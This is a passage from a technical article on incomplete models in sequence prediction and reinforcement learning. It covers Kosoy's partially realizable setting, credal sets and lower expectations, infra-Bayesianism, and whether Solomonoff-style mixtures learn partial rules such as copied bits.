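# Incomplete models and partial hypotheses in reinforcement learning

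## Learning when no hypothesis describes the whole environment

An incomplete model is a hypothesis that specifies some features of an environment and leaves the rest open. A sailor who believes that a certain kind of cloud always brings rain, but has no opinion about when the cloud will appear, is using one. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees start from complete models, which give a probability for every possible sequence of observations. The theory works well if one of these models is true. If none is, the learner needs either a weaker guarantee or another kind of hypothesis. Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) showed how to make forecasts with incomplete models. The idea later grew into infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel.

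### Predicting and acting

In sequence prediction, a learner sees observations one at a time and makes a forecast before each one. A forecaster is any rule that turns the observations so far into probabilities for either the next observation or the whole future.

In reinforcement learning, the learner also acts. On each round it picks an action, then receives an observation and a reward, and it tries to maximize its total reward over many rounds. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird with three levers. Each lever releases seeds with a fixed probability, which the bird can learn only by stepping on the lever, so testing a doubtful lever means giving up a turn on the one that looks best. A policy is a rule that picks actions based on the history so far. Formally, an environment is a function that takes the history and the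 latest action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation.

A Bayesian learner begins with a list of hypotheses about the environment and a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a weight. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the learner thinks a lever gives a reward either 90% or 30% of the time and assigns each possibility a weight of 0.5. One reward raises the weight on "90%" to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.9.

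### What the realizable and agnostic settings promise

Learning theorists call a setting realizable when the real environment exactly matches one of the learner's complete hypotheses. For a Bayesian with a countable list of hypotheses, this means that the prior has a "grain of truth", i.e. it gives the true hypothesis some positive weight. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on the "merging of opinions" then guarantees that the learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, even for the distant future. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes in a footnote that, when the learner acts, this guarantee covers only the policy it actually follows. For example, the bird may stay wrong forever about a lever it has stopped trying.

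Without the grain of truth, a learner's forecasts may or may not settle. The same piece considers a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias and treats all biases as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, this learner gives the next head a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2), by Laplace's rule. If the flips strictly alternate, the forecast settles at 1/2, which matches the long-run frequency but doesn't help predict any particular flip. If the flips come in blocks of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never settles. At the end of each block, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not occur in the next block.

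The agnostic setting, which Kosoy calls unrealizable, does not assume that any hypothesis is true. The guarantee is instead that, whatever happens, the learner does nearly as well as the best hypothesis or policy in some class. Regret is the shortfall against such a benchmark, so a regret figure is meaningful only if the benchmark is specified. If the best policy in the class would have earned 60 and the learner earned 52, its regret against that policy is 8.

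How useful this guarantee is depends on the task. In supervised learning, where a learner studies labelled examples, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. Reinforcement learning is much harder, as *An Incomplete Theory for RL* explains with a branching tree that has a reward hidden at one leaf. If the tree has 30 left-or-right choices on the way down, the class contains about a billion fixed routes. A wrong route gives no hint about where the reward lies, so in the worst case the learner has to try a large share of the routes, even though the logarithm of a billion is small.

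Kosoy objects to both the realizable and the agnostic setting. The realizable setting requires an environment simpler than the learner, because a forecaster has to do more computation than any hypothesis it runs. The agnostic setting usually gives guarantees only for short-term forecasts, because there is too little training data for longer ones. With daily records, a forecaster can test its predictions for the next day 365 times a year, but its predictions for the next year only once. A Bayesian learner in the realizable setting does not have this problem, because its forecasts hold over any time span once it has learned the true hypothesis.

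A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected to the point about computation, noting that a learner can sometimes identify a function that it could never feasibly compute. Suppose an unknown function gives either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a single query can tell them apart. For a network of n points with every connection present, the first function gives n and the second gives 1. Another commenter dismissed such cases as contrived. The objection has little force for forecasting, at least, because a forecaster must produce the probabilities as well as identify the rule behind them.

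### A sequence with half a rule

A simple bit sequence shows what a learner can lose by considering only complete hypotheses. The bits come in pairs. The first bit of each pair can be either 0 or 1, and the second copies it, so bit 2k equals bit 2k − 1 for every k. Part of the sequence might be 11 00 00 11 00 11. Kosoy credits the example to a 2009 list of open problems by Marcus Hutter, a theorist of universal prediction. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that "any child will quickly learn the pattern".

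The free bits could come from a fair coin, from football results, or from an opponent who reads the learner's forecasts and picks whichever bit the learner expects less. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) points out that they need not come from any computable process, so there may be no program for the learner to discover. Even when modelling the source is hopeless, the copies are still worth predicting. If the free bits come from a fair coin, a learner that knows the copying rule guesses 75% of all bits correctly on average, instead of 50%. Against the hostile opponent, it misses every free bit but gets every copy right, scoring 50%. A learner that made the same guess twice within each pair would get every bit wrong.

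Complete hypotheses work badly here because they must also assign probabilities to the free bits. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses. Under "toss and copy", a fair coin decides the first bit of each pair and the second bit copies it. Under "mostly ones", every bit is independently 1 with probability 0.95. Of the first hundred pairs, 95 are 11 and five are 00. "Toss and copy" gives every pair probability 0.5, while "mostly ones" gives 0.9025 to each 11 and 0.0025 to each 00. After the hundred pairs, the posterior odds favor "mostly ones" by about seven trillion to one, even though it lacks the copying rule and "toss and copy" has that rule exactly right. "Toss and copy" does worse because it gives each free bit a probability of only 0.5. A third hypothesis, with copying and a 95% share of ones, would beat both, but if the source is arbitrary, there is no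 end to the hypotheses that might have to be added in this way.

Ordinary classification has the same structure as this example. Lattimore and colleagues describe a sequence that alternates between images of characters and the codes for those characters. A fairly simple rule probably maps each image to its code, but the images may not be chosen by any simple or even computable process. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, use film files. Telling black-and-white films from colour ones should be easy to learn, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be very complex, and they doubt that it is even clear what "realistic" would mean there. A learner that only has to label the films should not need to model them first.

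### Uncertainty without probabilities

The learner has no basis for choosing a probability for the free bits. Uncertainty to which a learner assigns no probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with ordinary uncertainty, where one can reasonably choose a prior. Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and nothing more is known. The chance may even change from toss to toss. A Bayesian who spread probability evenly over the range would bet on the next toss as if the chance were 0.55, while a learner with Knightian uncertainty would keep the whole range.

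Mathematically, such a range is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. For the coin, it contains every distribution that gives heads a probability from 0.4 to 0.7. "Closed" means the set includes its end points. "Convex" means it includes every mixture of its members, so a set containing 0.4 and 0.7 must also contain their equal mixture, 0.55. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) shows that these requirements make no practical difference, since adding the missing mixtures and end points to a set leaves every worst-case expectation unchanged.

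That worst case is the lower expectation: the smallest expected value of a quantity over all the distributions in the credal set.

lower expectation of f under C = min, over all P in C, of E_P[f]

A bet that pays 1 on heads has a lower expectation of 0.4. The same bet on tails has a lower expectation of 0.3, because the least favourable coin for it lands heads 70% of the time. These lower expectations add up to 0.7, whereas the expectations of the two bets under any single probability distribution would add up to 1.

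People often price bets in a similar way. Kosoy recounts the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Each bet pays $100 if the ball drawn has the right colour. Subjects usually value red and black equally within an urn, but value bets on the unknown urn less than bets on the known one. No prior can reproduce this, because under any prior the values of the red and black bets on an urn sum to $100 (taking reward as proportional to money), so if the two are equal, each is worth $50. A credal set can reproduce it if, for example, the chance of red in the unknown urn lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Each bet on that urn is then worth $40, and each bet on the known urn is worth $50.

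A cautious learner can choose the action with the highest lower expectation, which is called the maximin value. If it can bet on either heads or tails with the 0.4-to-0.7 coin, it bets on heads, and the maximin value is 0.4. It can do better by randomizing. If it tosses a fair coin of its own to pick the bet, and the outcome cannot depend on that private toss, its expected payoff is 0.5 whatever the original coin's chance of heads. The arithmetic is the same as in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but in Kosoy's reading no actual opponent need exist, and the imaginary one represents the learner's caution about what it cannot quantify.

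Maximin value also supplies a new benchmark for regret. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, take the maximin value under a model, multiply it by the number of rounds, and subtract the learner's expected total reward in whichever environment, among those the model permits, makes the difference largest:

regret against M over T rounds = max, over environments consistent with M, of (T × maximin value of M − expected total reward)

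Suppose the two bets are the only actions. Over 100 rounds, the benchmark is 40. A learner that always bets on tails can expect as little as 30, so its regret is 10, and one that always bets on heads has regret 0. This standard is modest, since if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, always betting on tails has an expected reward of 30, which is 40 less than that of the best fixed bet.

### The partially realizable setting

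Kosoy assumes that at least one incomplete model on the learner's list is true, though the list may contain no complete description of the environment. An incomplete model is true when the real environment is one of the possibilities it permits. This setting lies between the realizable and agnostic ones, and Kosoy calls it "partially realizable", and elsewhere quasi-realizable. For the paired bits, the learner's list needs to include only the copying rule. The free bits may be anything, including the choices of an adversary who responds to the forecasts.

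In return, the learner gets a guarantee about the features that the true model fixes. For any fixed number of pairs ahead, the probability that Kosoy's forecaster gives to a match in that pair tends to 1. This partly answers the complaint about short-term guarantees, though the convergence is weaker than the merging of opinions that a Bayesian gets in the realizable setting. The copying rule guarantees nothing about the free bits.

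For a learner that acts, the guarantee concerns reward. Several incomplete models can be true at once. For example, if a coin lands heads 65% of the time, then "at least 40% heads" and "at least 60% heads" are both true. Appel and Kosoy observe that an algorithm with low regret against every model in its class will earn, on average, at least about the best maximin value among the true models. In the coin example, that is about 0.6 a round from betting on heads. The learner need not know beforehand which models are true. Kosoy acknowledges in the 2024 thesis that this benchmark is weaker than the best fixed action in hindsight.

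The setting still requires an assumption about the world, but a weaker one. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well with fixed probabilities, but can describe the people around it only with a set of probability distributions. If someone behaves in a way that the set excludes, the model is false and its guarantee no longer holds.

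## What an incomplete model says

Kosoy defines an incomplete model as a convex set M of probability measures on infinite sequences of observations. Each measure gives a probability to every event in the sequence, from "the first three bits are 101" to "ones never stop appearing". The real environment is also a probability measure, μ, and a model is true when μ belongs to M. A complete model is a set with only one member. The set of all measures is the vacuous model, which is true of any environment but doesn't help predict anything.

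An earlier forum post by Kosoy, *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage agents*, gives an example with only two bits, which the model requires to differ. A distribution over the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 consists of four probabilities that add up to 1, so all the distributions form a tetrahedron with one outcome at each corner. The model is the edge joining the 01 corner to the 10 corner.

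Averaging over the edge would produce a different hypothesis, its midpoint, which gives 01 and 10 a probability of 1/2 each. The incomplete model doesn't specify those probabilities. Kosoy made the same point about convex sets in general on the podcast AXRP (2021).

### Three kinds of partial rule

The copied bits belong to a family of models that fix the next observation at certain times only. To write one down, choose the times at which the rule applies, and for each of them give a function K that turns the history into a distribution over the next observation. M is then the set of all measures that satisfy

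P(next observation = o | history y) = K(y)(o), whenever the rule applies.

In the copied-bits example, the rule applies at every even-numbered position, where K assigns probability 1 to a repeat of the previous bit. K could instead assign the repeat a probability of 0.9. The model places no condition on the odd-numbered positions. Kosoy notes that, for predicting only the next observation, models in this family are equivalent to specialists, which are experts that abstain on some rounds.

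A model can also apply at every step but fix only one feature of the observation. In Kosoy's example, the possible observations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the model predicts only that the next one is odd. The probabilities of 1 and 3 must then add up to 1, but they can be split in any proportion. The lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 if the observation is odd is therefore 1, while the lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 only if it is 3 is 0.

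Kosoy's last example fixes no feature with certainty. There are three possible observations, and the model requires each to have a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This describes any process seen through a certain kind of faulty sensor, one that ignores the real state with probability 0.3 and outputs a uniformly random reading instead. Let q₀, q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of the three real states at some step. The sensor shows reading i if it works and the state is i, or if it fails and happens to pick i:

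pᵢ = 0.7 × qᵢ + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.7 × qᵢ + 0.1

Since qᵢ cannot be negative, pᵢ is at least 0.1. Conversely, suppose the three readings' probabilities are all at least 0.1, and let qᵢ = (pᵢ − 0.1) / 0.7. These numbers are not negative and add up to (1 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 1, so they are a possible distribution of real states. The model therefore contains exactly the environments that such a sensor could produce, whatever process determines the real states. Each reading's probability is also at most 0.8, because the other two add up to at least 0.2.

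A single mismatched pair refutes the copying rule, but no finite list of readings strictly refutes the sensor model, because every list has positive probability under it. A thousand zeros in a row, however, would have a probability of at most 0.8^1000.

Kosoy's forum post also shows how a short program can define such a set. The program reads fair coin flips from one source and what Kosoy calls "Knightian coin flips", which have no probabilities, from another. Fixing the contents of the second source gives the output an ordinary probability distribution. The model consists of the distributions for all possible contents, together with their mixtures. To model the copied bits, the program takes one Knightian bit and prints it twice. To model the sensor, it prints a random reading with probability 0.3 and otherwise prints one from the Knightian source. The program may look up a different Knightian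 entry for each history, so the part the model leaves open can depend on everything printed so far. That part can even be uncomputable, although the program is only a few lines long.

### Why convexity costs nothing

A mixture of two members μ and ν describes an environment that tosses a coin once, at the start, and follows either μ or ν from then on.

The rule that all bits are the same permits two sequences, 000… and 111…, and the convex set also contains every mixture of the two. In a mixture, the first bit may be uncertain, but every later bit equals it. Including the mixtures does not weaken the rule, because a sequence such as 0110 still has probability zero.

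The same reasoning applies to guarantees about forecasts. If a forecaster succeeds with probability 1 in environment μ and in environment ν, it also succeeds with probability 1 when a coin toss decides between them. Kosoy therefore remarks that the convergence theorem for incomplete models would hold without assuming convexity.

Some claims, such as "the two bits are independent", disappear when one adds the mixtures. The bits are independent under a distribution that always gives 00 and under one that always gives 11, but in an equal mixture of the two, each bit determines the other. The four distributions that always give the same pair are the corners of the tetrahedron, so their mixtures fill it and the model no longer rules out any distribution. A forecaster loses nothing it could have used, because it sees the pair only once and any single pair is compatible with independence.

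### Models that are true together

Two different complete models cannot both be true, because the environment is a single probability measure. A Bayesian hypothesis can therefore gain weight only at the expense of others. Several incomplete models can be true of the same environment, and these need not compete. In Kosoy's theorem, the forecasts converge to every true model on the list.

When two models both hold, the environment lies in their intersection, which is also convex. The intersection can imply things that neither model implies alone. Suppose one model is the copying rule, and the other requires the first bit of each pair to be 1 with probability at least 0.9. Neither model alone guarantees a positive probability that the second bit is 1, but together they guarantee at least 0.9. If one model is vacuous, the intersection is the other model. If the intersection is empty, the models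 contradict each other. For example, "the next observation is odd" contradicts "each of the four observations has a probability of at least 0.1".

A learner may instead believe that at least one of two models holds. AXRP describes the corresponding operation as combining the two sets and adding all mixtures of their members. The result is a kind of logic with "and" and "or", but one of the usual laws fails. Take three complete models of a coin, with chances of heads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. "0.2 or 0.8" becomes the range from 0.2 to 0.8, which includes 0.5, so "0.5, and also 0.2 or 0.8" is consistent. Yet "0.5 and 0.2" is a contradiction, and so is "0.5 and 0.8". In ordinary logic, "0.5, and also 0.2 or 0.8" would then be a contradiction too.

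A learner can also weight the models, as a Bayesian weights complete hypotheses. In Kosoy's forum post, the weighted combination contains every distribution formed by picking one from each set and averaging them with those weights. With equal weights on "0.4 to 0.7" and "0.8 to 1", the combined range is 0.6 to 0.85.

### Conditioning on a history

A forecaster needs to know what a model implies after some observations have come in. If there are only finitely many possible histories of a given length, Kosoy's method is to condition each member on the history separately, leave out the members that gave it probability zero, and take the closure of what remains:

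M given y = closure of { μ( · | y) : μ in M, μ(y) > 0 }

Under the copying rule, if the first bit is 1, the second is certainly 1 and the third is unconstrained. After 10, the set is empty because no member gives a mismatch positive probability.

The conditioned set is still convex, even though conditioning changes the weights in a mixture. Suppose the history has probability 0.9 under μ and 0.1 under ν. Conditioning their equal mixture produces a 90:10 mixture of the conditioned measures, because the history is nine times as likely under μ. To get an equal mixture after conditioning, the starting weights must be 0.1 on μ and 0.9 on ν. Every mixture of the conditioned measures comes from some starting mixture in this way, so the conditioned set contains them all.

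The closure matters when a member of the set gives the history a very small probability. Suppose a model of two bits requires only that the probability of 11 is at least the square of the probability that the first bit is 1. If the first bit is 1 with probability 0.01, then 11 has probability at least 0.0001, so given a first 1, the second bit is 1 with probability at least 0.01. Making the first 1 rarer allows this conditional probability to be as close to 0 as we like, but never 0. Taking the closure adds 0 as a possible value.

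This kind of conditioning does not always narrow a model. Suppose a coin has a fixed chance of heads somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Every value in that range gives every finite record of tosses a positive probability, so conditioning rules none of them out, and the range for the next toss is still 0.4 to 0.7 after a million tosses. A Bayesian with a prior over the range would have settled close to the true value long before then. A learner with incomplete models can narrow the range only by using other models on its list, such as "the chance of heads is at least 0.65".

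Continuous observations generally require more than the formula above. If each observation is a temperature with unlimited decimal places, any exact history typically has probability zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. A single measure still has conditional probabilities, but their values are arbitrary on some collection of histories that has probability zero under that measure. A set M may contain infinitely many measures, each with its own such collection, and together these collections might cover every history.

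Kosoy's solution is to ask for less than an exact answer. A "regular upper bound" assigns to each history y a set N(y) that is large enough to contain whatever M implies there. It has to meet three conditions:

- Each N(y) is convex.
- For each μ in M, the conditional version of μ belongs to N(y) for all histories y except some with total probability zero under μ.
- N(y) fits together across neighbouring histories. If a series of histories approaches y, and measures taken from their sets approach some limit, then the limit belongs to N(y).

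These conditions allow N(y) to be too large. The set of all measures always satisfies them, but then the forecaster's guarantee that its forecasts approach N(y) is worthless. When there are finitely many histories, the set in the formula above is the smallest regular upper bound. When observations are real numbers or lists of them, Kosoy builds a bound by conditioning on a small ball around the history and letting the ball shrink.

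Even simple cases can allow more than one useful choice. For rules that apply at certain times, Kosoy gives a bound containing every measure that begins with the observed history and follows the rule from then on. For the copied bits, this set is not empty after the mismatch 10, and all later pairs must still match. Both choices are legitimate because a mismatch has probability zero if the copying rule is true.

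### Where the idea and its names came from

The copied bits come from Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), which starts from Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture of all computable probability distributions. Solomonoff induction learns to predict any sequence that one of these distributions generates. Hutter left open whether it would also learn a relation between some of the bits when the rest came from no computable source. Bauwens and Kuznetsov were still working on such questions in 2026.

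Kosoy proposed incomplete models in a forum post on Bayes-Savage agents, starting from a problem in game theory. Two learners of equal power cannot each contain a full simulation of the other, but each might still notice some facts about the other's behavior, and incomplete models were meant as a way to state those facts. A later post, *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction markets*, suggested learning them with a method that other researchers had devised for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The 2017 paper did this for forecasting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work, used "incomplete" and "partial" interchangeably when it announced the paper in *New paper* (2018).

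Kosoy later called the wider approach "quasi-Bayesian". Cozman had already used the name in *A Derivation of Quasi-Bayesian Theory* (1997) for a theory that derives convex sets of distributions and lower expectations from axioms about preferences. Such sets are the basic objects of imprecise probability, an established field. According to the account on AXRP, Kosoy had read little about the field on first having the idea. Kosoy sees the link to reinforcement learning as the main novelty.

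Kosoy and Appel, who writes as Diffractor, introduced the name "infra-Bayesianism" in a series of posts in August 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that the series began as an attempt to summarize the posts on incomplete models and ended up superseding them. Its more general hypotheses are convex sets of measures that need not add up to 1, each paired with a constant for the utility expected in histories that did not occur. These additions keep an agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. Conditioning each member of an ordinary credal set can fail to do this. Ordinary credal sets remain the simplest case, and Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction that Kosoy and Appel now recommend, uses them throughout.

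## Whether a Bayesian mixture of complete models can learn a partial rule

"Toss and copy" lost to "mostly ones" when the list of hypotheses was very short. A mixture could instead include every computable hypothesis. If that mixture learns the copying rule on its own, a forecaster does not need incomplete models, at least in principle.

### A mixture of every computable source

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is a mixture of this kind. Imagine a universal computer, which can run any program, reading fair coin flips as its program. Solomonoff's probability for a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

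S(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over the programs p whose output begins with x

Each program counts only up to the point where it has printed x. A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple explanations get most of the weight. Hutter explains that S is also a Bayesian mixture, in which a hypothesis that takes k bits to describe has a prior weight of 2^(−k).

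Because of these weights, the mixture's forecasts are never much worse overall than those of any hypothesis on its list. Suppose a forecaster's loss on each bit is −ln of the probability it gave to that bit. The mixture's total loss then exceeds that of a k-bit hypothesis by at most k ln 2, plus a constant that depends on the choice of computer. If the hypothesis is true, the squared errors of the mixture's forecasts have an expected sum of at most (k/2) ln 2 plus a constant. For a 100-bit hypothesis, this bound is about 35 plus the constant over the whole infinite sequence.

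This bound is too loose to show that the mixture learns to predict copied bits when the free bits come from an arbitrary source. Because "toss and copy" is on the list, the mixture loses at most ln 2 = 0.69 per pair, apart from the constant, but that limit covers both bits of the pair. If 95% of the free bits are ones and the mixture forecasts them accordingly, it loses only about 0.20 on the average free bit. It could then give the correct value of every copied bit a probability of only 0.61 and still satisfy the bound. Other hypotheses on the list rule out this case, but an arbitrary source may not match any of them.

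### The copied bits, with and without normalization

Some programs print a few bits and then stop or loop forever, so S(x0) + S(x1) is less than S(x), and the forecasts for the next bit add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the sequence ends. A normalized version of the predictor divides each forecast by the sum of the two.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the unnormalized predictor can fail on the copied bits. Their construction uses the predictor's own probabilities to choose the free bits. No program can compute S exactly, but one can approximate it from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The construction fixes a number n and starts with the empty string. Whenever the approximation for one of the two continuations passes 2^(−n), it appends the other bit. Each step discards at least 2^(−n) of the probability, so the process stalls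 after at most 2^n steps, with neither continuation above 2^(−n). The string it has reached can be described by giving the procedure and n. Describing n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so S gives the string a probability of roughly 1/n². For n = 30, ignoring constants, the string has a probability of about 1/900, while its two continuations together have at most two billionths, so nearly all of the probability is on the sequence ending there.

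Lattimore and colleagues join such strings, chosen to meet ever stricter requirements, into one infinite sequence and then write each bit twice. Programs that stopped after a certain bit now correspond to programs that stop just before its copy. So at infinitely many copies, the predicted probability of the correct bit is below 1 by at least some fixed amount.

The failure is limited, because the missing probability goes to the sequence ending and not to the wrong bit. A learner that guessed the more likely bit would eventually get every copy right. Bauwens and Kuznetsov define universal mixtures more broadly and think the failure affects only some of them.

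The normalized predictor learns every computable sub-pattern. More exactly, suppose a program reads the history and always either predicts the next bit or abstains. If it makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, the normalized probability of the bits it predicts tends to 1.

The proof compares S(x) with F(x), the corresponding sum over programs that print exactly x and then declare themselves finished. Consider the programs that print the true sequence up to one of the rule's predictions and then print the wrong bit. Since the rule is computable, another program can monitor the output and cut it off at the first violation. The violation serves as an end marker, so each of these programs becomes one that prints a finished string. The wrong continuation therefore has about the same probability under S as under F, up to a constant factor. Flipping the last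 bit of a finished string adds only a few bits to the program, so F is also about the same for the right and wrong continuations. If x is the true sequence up to and including the predicted bit, then

normalized probability of the wrong bit ≤ constant × F(x) / S(x)

This ratio tends to 0 along every infinite sequence. For example, if the sequence is all zeros, the program "print zeros forever" contributes the same amount to S however long x is, while a program that prints exactly n zeros must also specify n. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved the general result in 2010 but did not publish it. Andreev and Kumok (2014) thank Miller for a copy of the note in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*. Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public proof, but their own results imply, without using the 2010 result, that the normalized predictor converges.

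The argument requires a rule whose computation always finishes, with either a prediction or an abstention. Suppose bit n is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 otherwise. A rule could run the nth program and predict 1 if it halts, but if the program runs forever, the rule does too and never outputs an abstention. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that their theorem fails for such rules, but left the question open.

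### How quickly the errors shrink

Lattimore and colleagues also asked how fast the predictions converge. They suggested that the total error on the predicted bits might be at most a constant times the length of the rule's shortest program. Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that the error can exceed this bound.

Let eₙ be the normalized probability of the wrong bit at position n, counting only positions where the rule makes a prediction, and let k be the length of a program for the rule. The squared errors have a finite sum:

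sum of eₙ² ≤ constant × k⁴ × 4^k

More generally, for any power γ greater than 1, the sum of eₙ^γ is at most a constant times k^(2γ) × 2^(γk). The errors themselves satisfy a weaker bound, which grows with the number of bits N:

sum of eₙ up to N ≤ constant × k² × 2^k × (log N)² × (log log N)²

For some rules this sum grows without limit. There are arbitrarily long strings on which it is at least a constant times log N / (log log N)², even if the rule is only that every second bit is 0. The errors 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on behave similarly. The first million add up to about 14.4 and the total grows without limit, but the sum of their squares stays below 1.65.

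Andreev and Kumok devised the game behind these results. Two players, whom Bauwens and Kuznetsov call Alice and Bob, play on a binary tree. Alice puts weights on the nodes, up to a total of 1. Bob sends one unit of flow down from the root and divides it at each branch. Neither can take anything back. Alice tries to find a path along which the ratios of her weights to Bob's flow add up to a large number. Her weights represent the probability the mixture gives to breaking the rule at each point, and his flow represents a hypothesis that obeys the rule.

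If Bob knew all the weights in advance, he could divide the flow in proportion to the weight further down each branch, and the sum would never exceed 1. But he has to respond move by move. Alice can begin by putting a weight of 1/4 on the left-hand node and on the left-hand node below it. If Bob sends less than half of the flow to the left, both ratios exceed 1/2. If he sends more than half, less than half is left for the right, and Alice gets a ratio above 1 by putting her remaining 1/2 there. If he sends exactly half, she can upset the balance with one more small weight. By nesting such moves, she can make the sum as large as she likes. But the depth of the tree grows exponentially with the sum she wants, so the errors accumulate only about as fast as log N.

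When the score uses squared ratios, Bob can keep the sum below a fixed number. His flow is then a hypothesis in the mixture, with a description only slightly longer than k bits, so the mixture's probabilities can be lower than his by a factor of about 2^k. Squaring this factor gives the 4^k in the bound. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound is possible for general rules, so the exponential factor may come from the method of proof more than from the predictor.

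They do have a polynomial bound for classification, where the sequence alternates between inputs and labels and the rule computes each label from its input within a fixed time limit:

sum of squared errors on the labels ≤ constant × k³ × (log k)⁴

Lengthening the rule from 50 to 100 bits multiplies this bound by about 15, and the general bound by about 2 × 10³¹. The proof uses an idea from the halving algorithm. Given 2^k candidate rules, the learner predicts whatever most of the surviving candidates predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a learner with a correct rule on its list makes at most k mistakes. The time limit makes it possible to list the candidates.

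A mixture whose hypotheses take the inputs as given and assign probabilities only to the labels does better still. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that its absolute errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, where k ln 2 is about 69 for a 100-bit classifier. The ordinary mixture has no such bound, even when every label is 0. Hypotheses that predict only the labels are in effect incomplete models that apply only at certain times, so by this measure partial hypotheses have an advantage even when computing power is unlimited.

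### A predictor whose forecasts its hypotheses can use

A more direct way to keep the free bits out of the calculation is to compare the mixture with a hypothesis that follows the rule on the copies and repeats the mixture's forecasts on the free bits. The two have identical losses on the free bits, so the difference in their total losses, at most about k ln 2, comes entirely from the copies.

This argument does not apply to ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its forecasts are only "limit computable". *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) compares a program that computes such a quantity to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment for a preliminary answer. The answers converge, but there is no guarantee of how close the current one is to the limit. A hypothesis built from these forecasts therefore need not be on the mixture's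 list. An oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that determines whether any program halts, would make the forecasts computable. But it would also make more hypotheses computable, and the forecasts of a mixture that included them would not be computable even with the oracle.

Kusum avoids this regress with reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015 for players who reason about one another. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Given this history, does this program print 1 with probability above p?" The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle.

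Letting a program ask an oracle about the program's own output seems to invite contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to print a particular symbol, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no would be correct, so the oracle answers at random, with equal chances. The program then prints each symbol with probability 1/2, which is exactly the threshold in the question, and the definition allows the oracle to give either answer there.

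For each program and history, the oracle's answers imply a value q. The oracle answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q, and it may randomize only if p equals q. If the program always prints a bit, q is its true probability of printing 1. If the program sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. Every program therefore defines a proper probability measure, with forecasts that add up to 1. A program can find q to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and ten questions narrow that interval to about a thousandth.

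Wyeth and colleagues construct a predictor that belongs to this class of measures and assigns every string at least as much probability as a mixture of all the measures in the class. Other programs in the class can query its forecasts, so any hypothesis that computably modifies those forecasts is also in the class. Kusum uses this property to prove a bound for incomplete models.

The models give computable lower and upper limits, l and u, for the probability that the next bit is 1:

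l(history) ≤ P(next bit = 1 | history) ≤ u(history)

For the copying rule, both limits equal the previous bit when a copy is due, and they are 0 and 1 when the next bit is free. If a coin's chance of heads may vary between 0.4 and 0.7, those are the limits at every toss. A closed convex set of distributions over a single bit is always an interval, so this format covers every such constraint on one bit at a time, provided the limits are computable.

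The next step in the proof is to construct a comparison hypothesis by moving each of the predictor's forecasts to the nearest permitted value. With limits of 0.4 and 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.7, and a forecast of 0.5 stays the same. This hypothesis is in the class, and a program for the limits l and u plus a fixed amount of code specifies it. If k is the length of the shortest such program for both limits, the predictor's total log loss can never exceed the hypothesis's by more than (k + C) ln 2, where C is a constant that does not depend on the model.

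Each forecast outside the interval uses up some of that allowance. Suppose the predictor says 0.9 and the true chance is 0.6. The comparison hypothesis, which says 0.7, then has an expected gain of

0.6 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.29

The gain is smallest when the true chance is at the near end of the interval. At 0.7 it is about 0.15. A standard inequality, due to Pinsker, shows that it is always at least 2d², where d is the distance from the forecast to the interval. Here d is 0.2, so the minimum is 0.08. Adding up over all time gives

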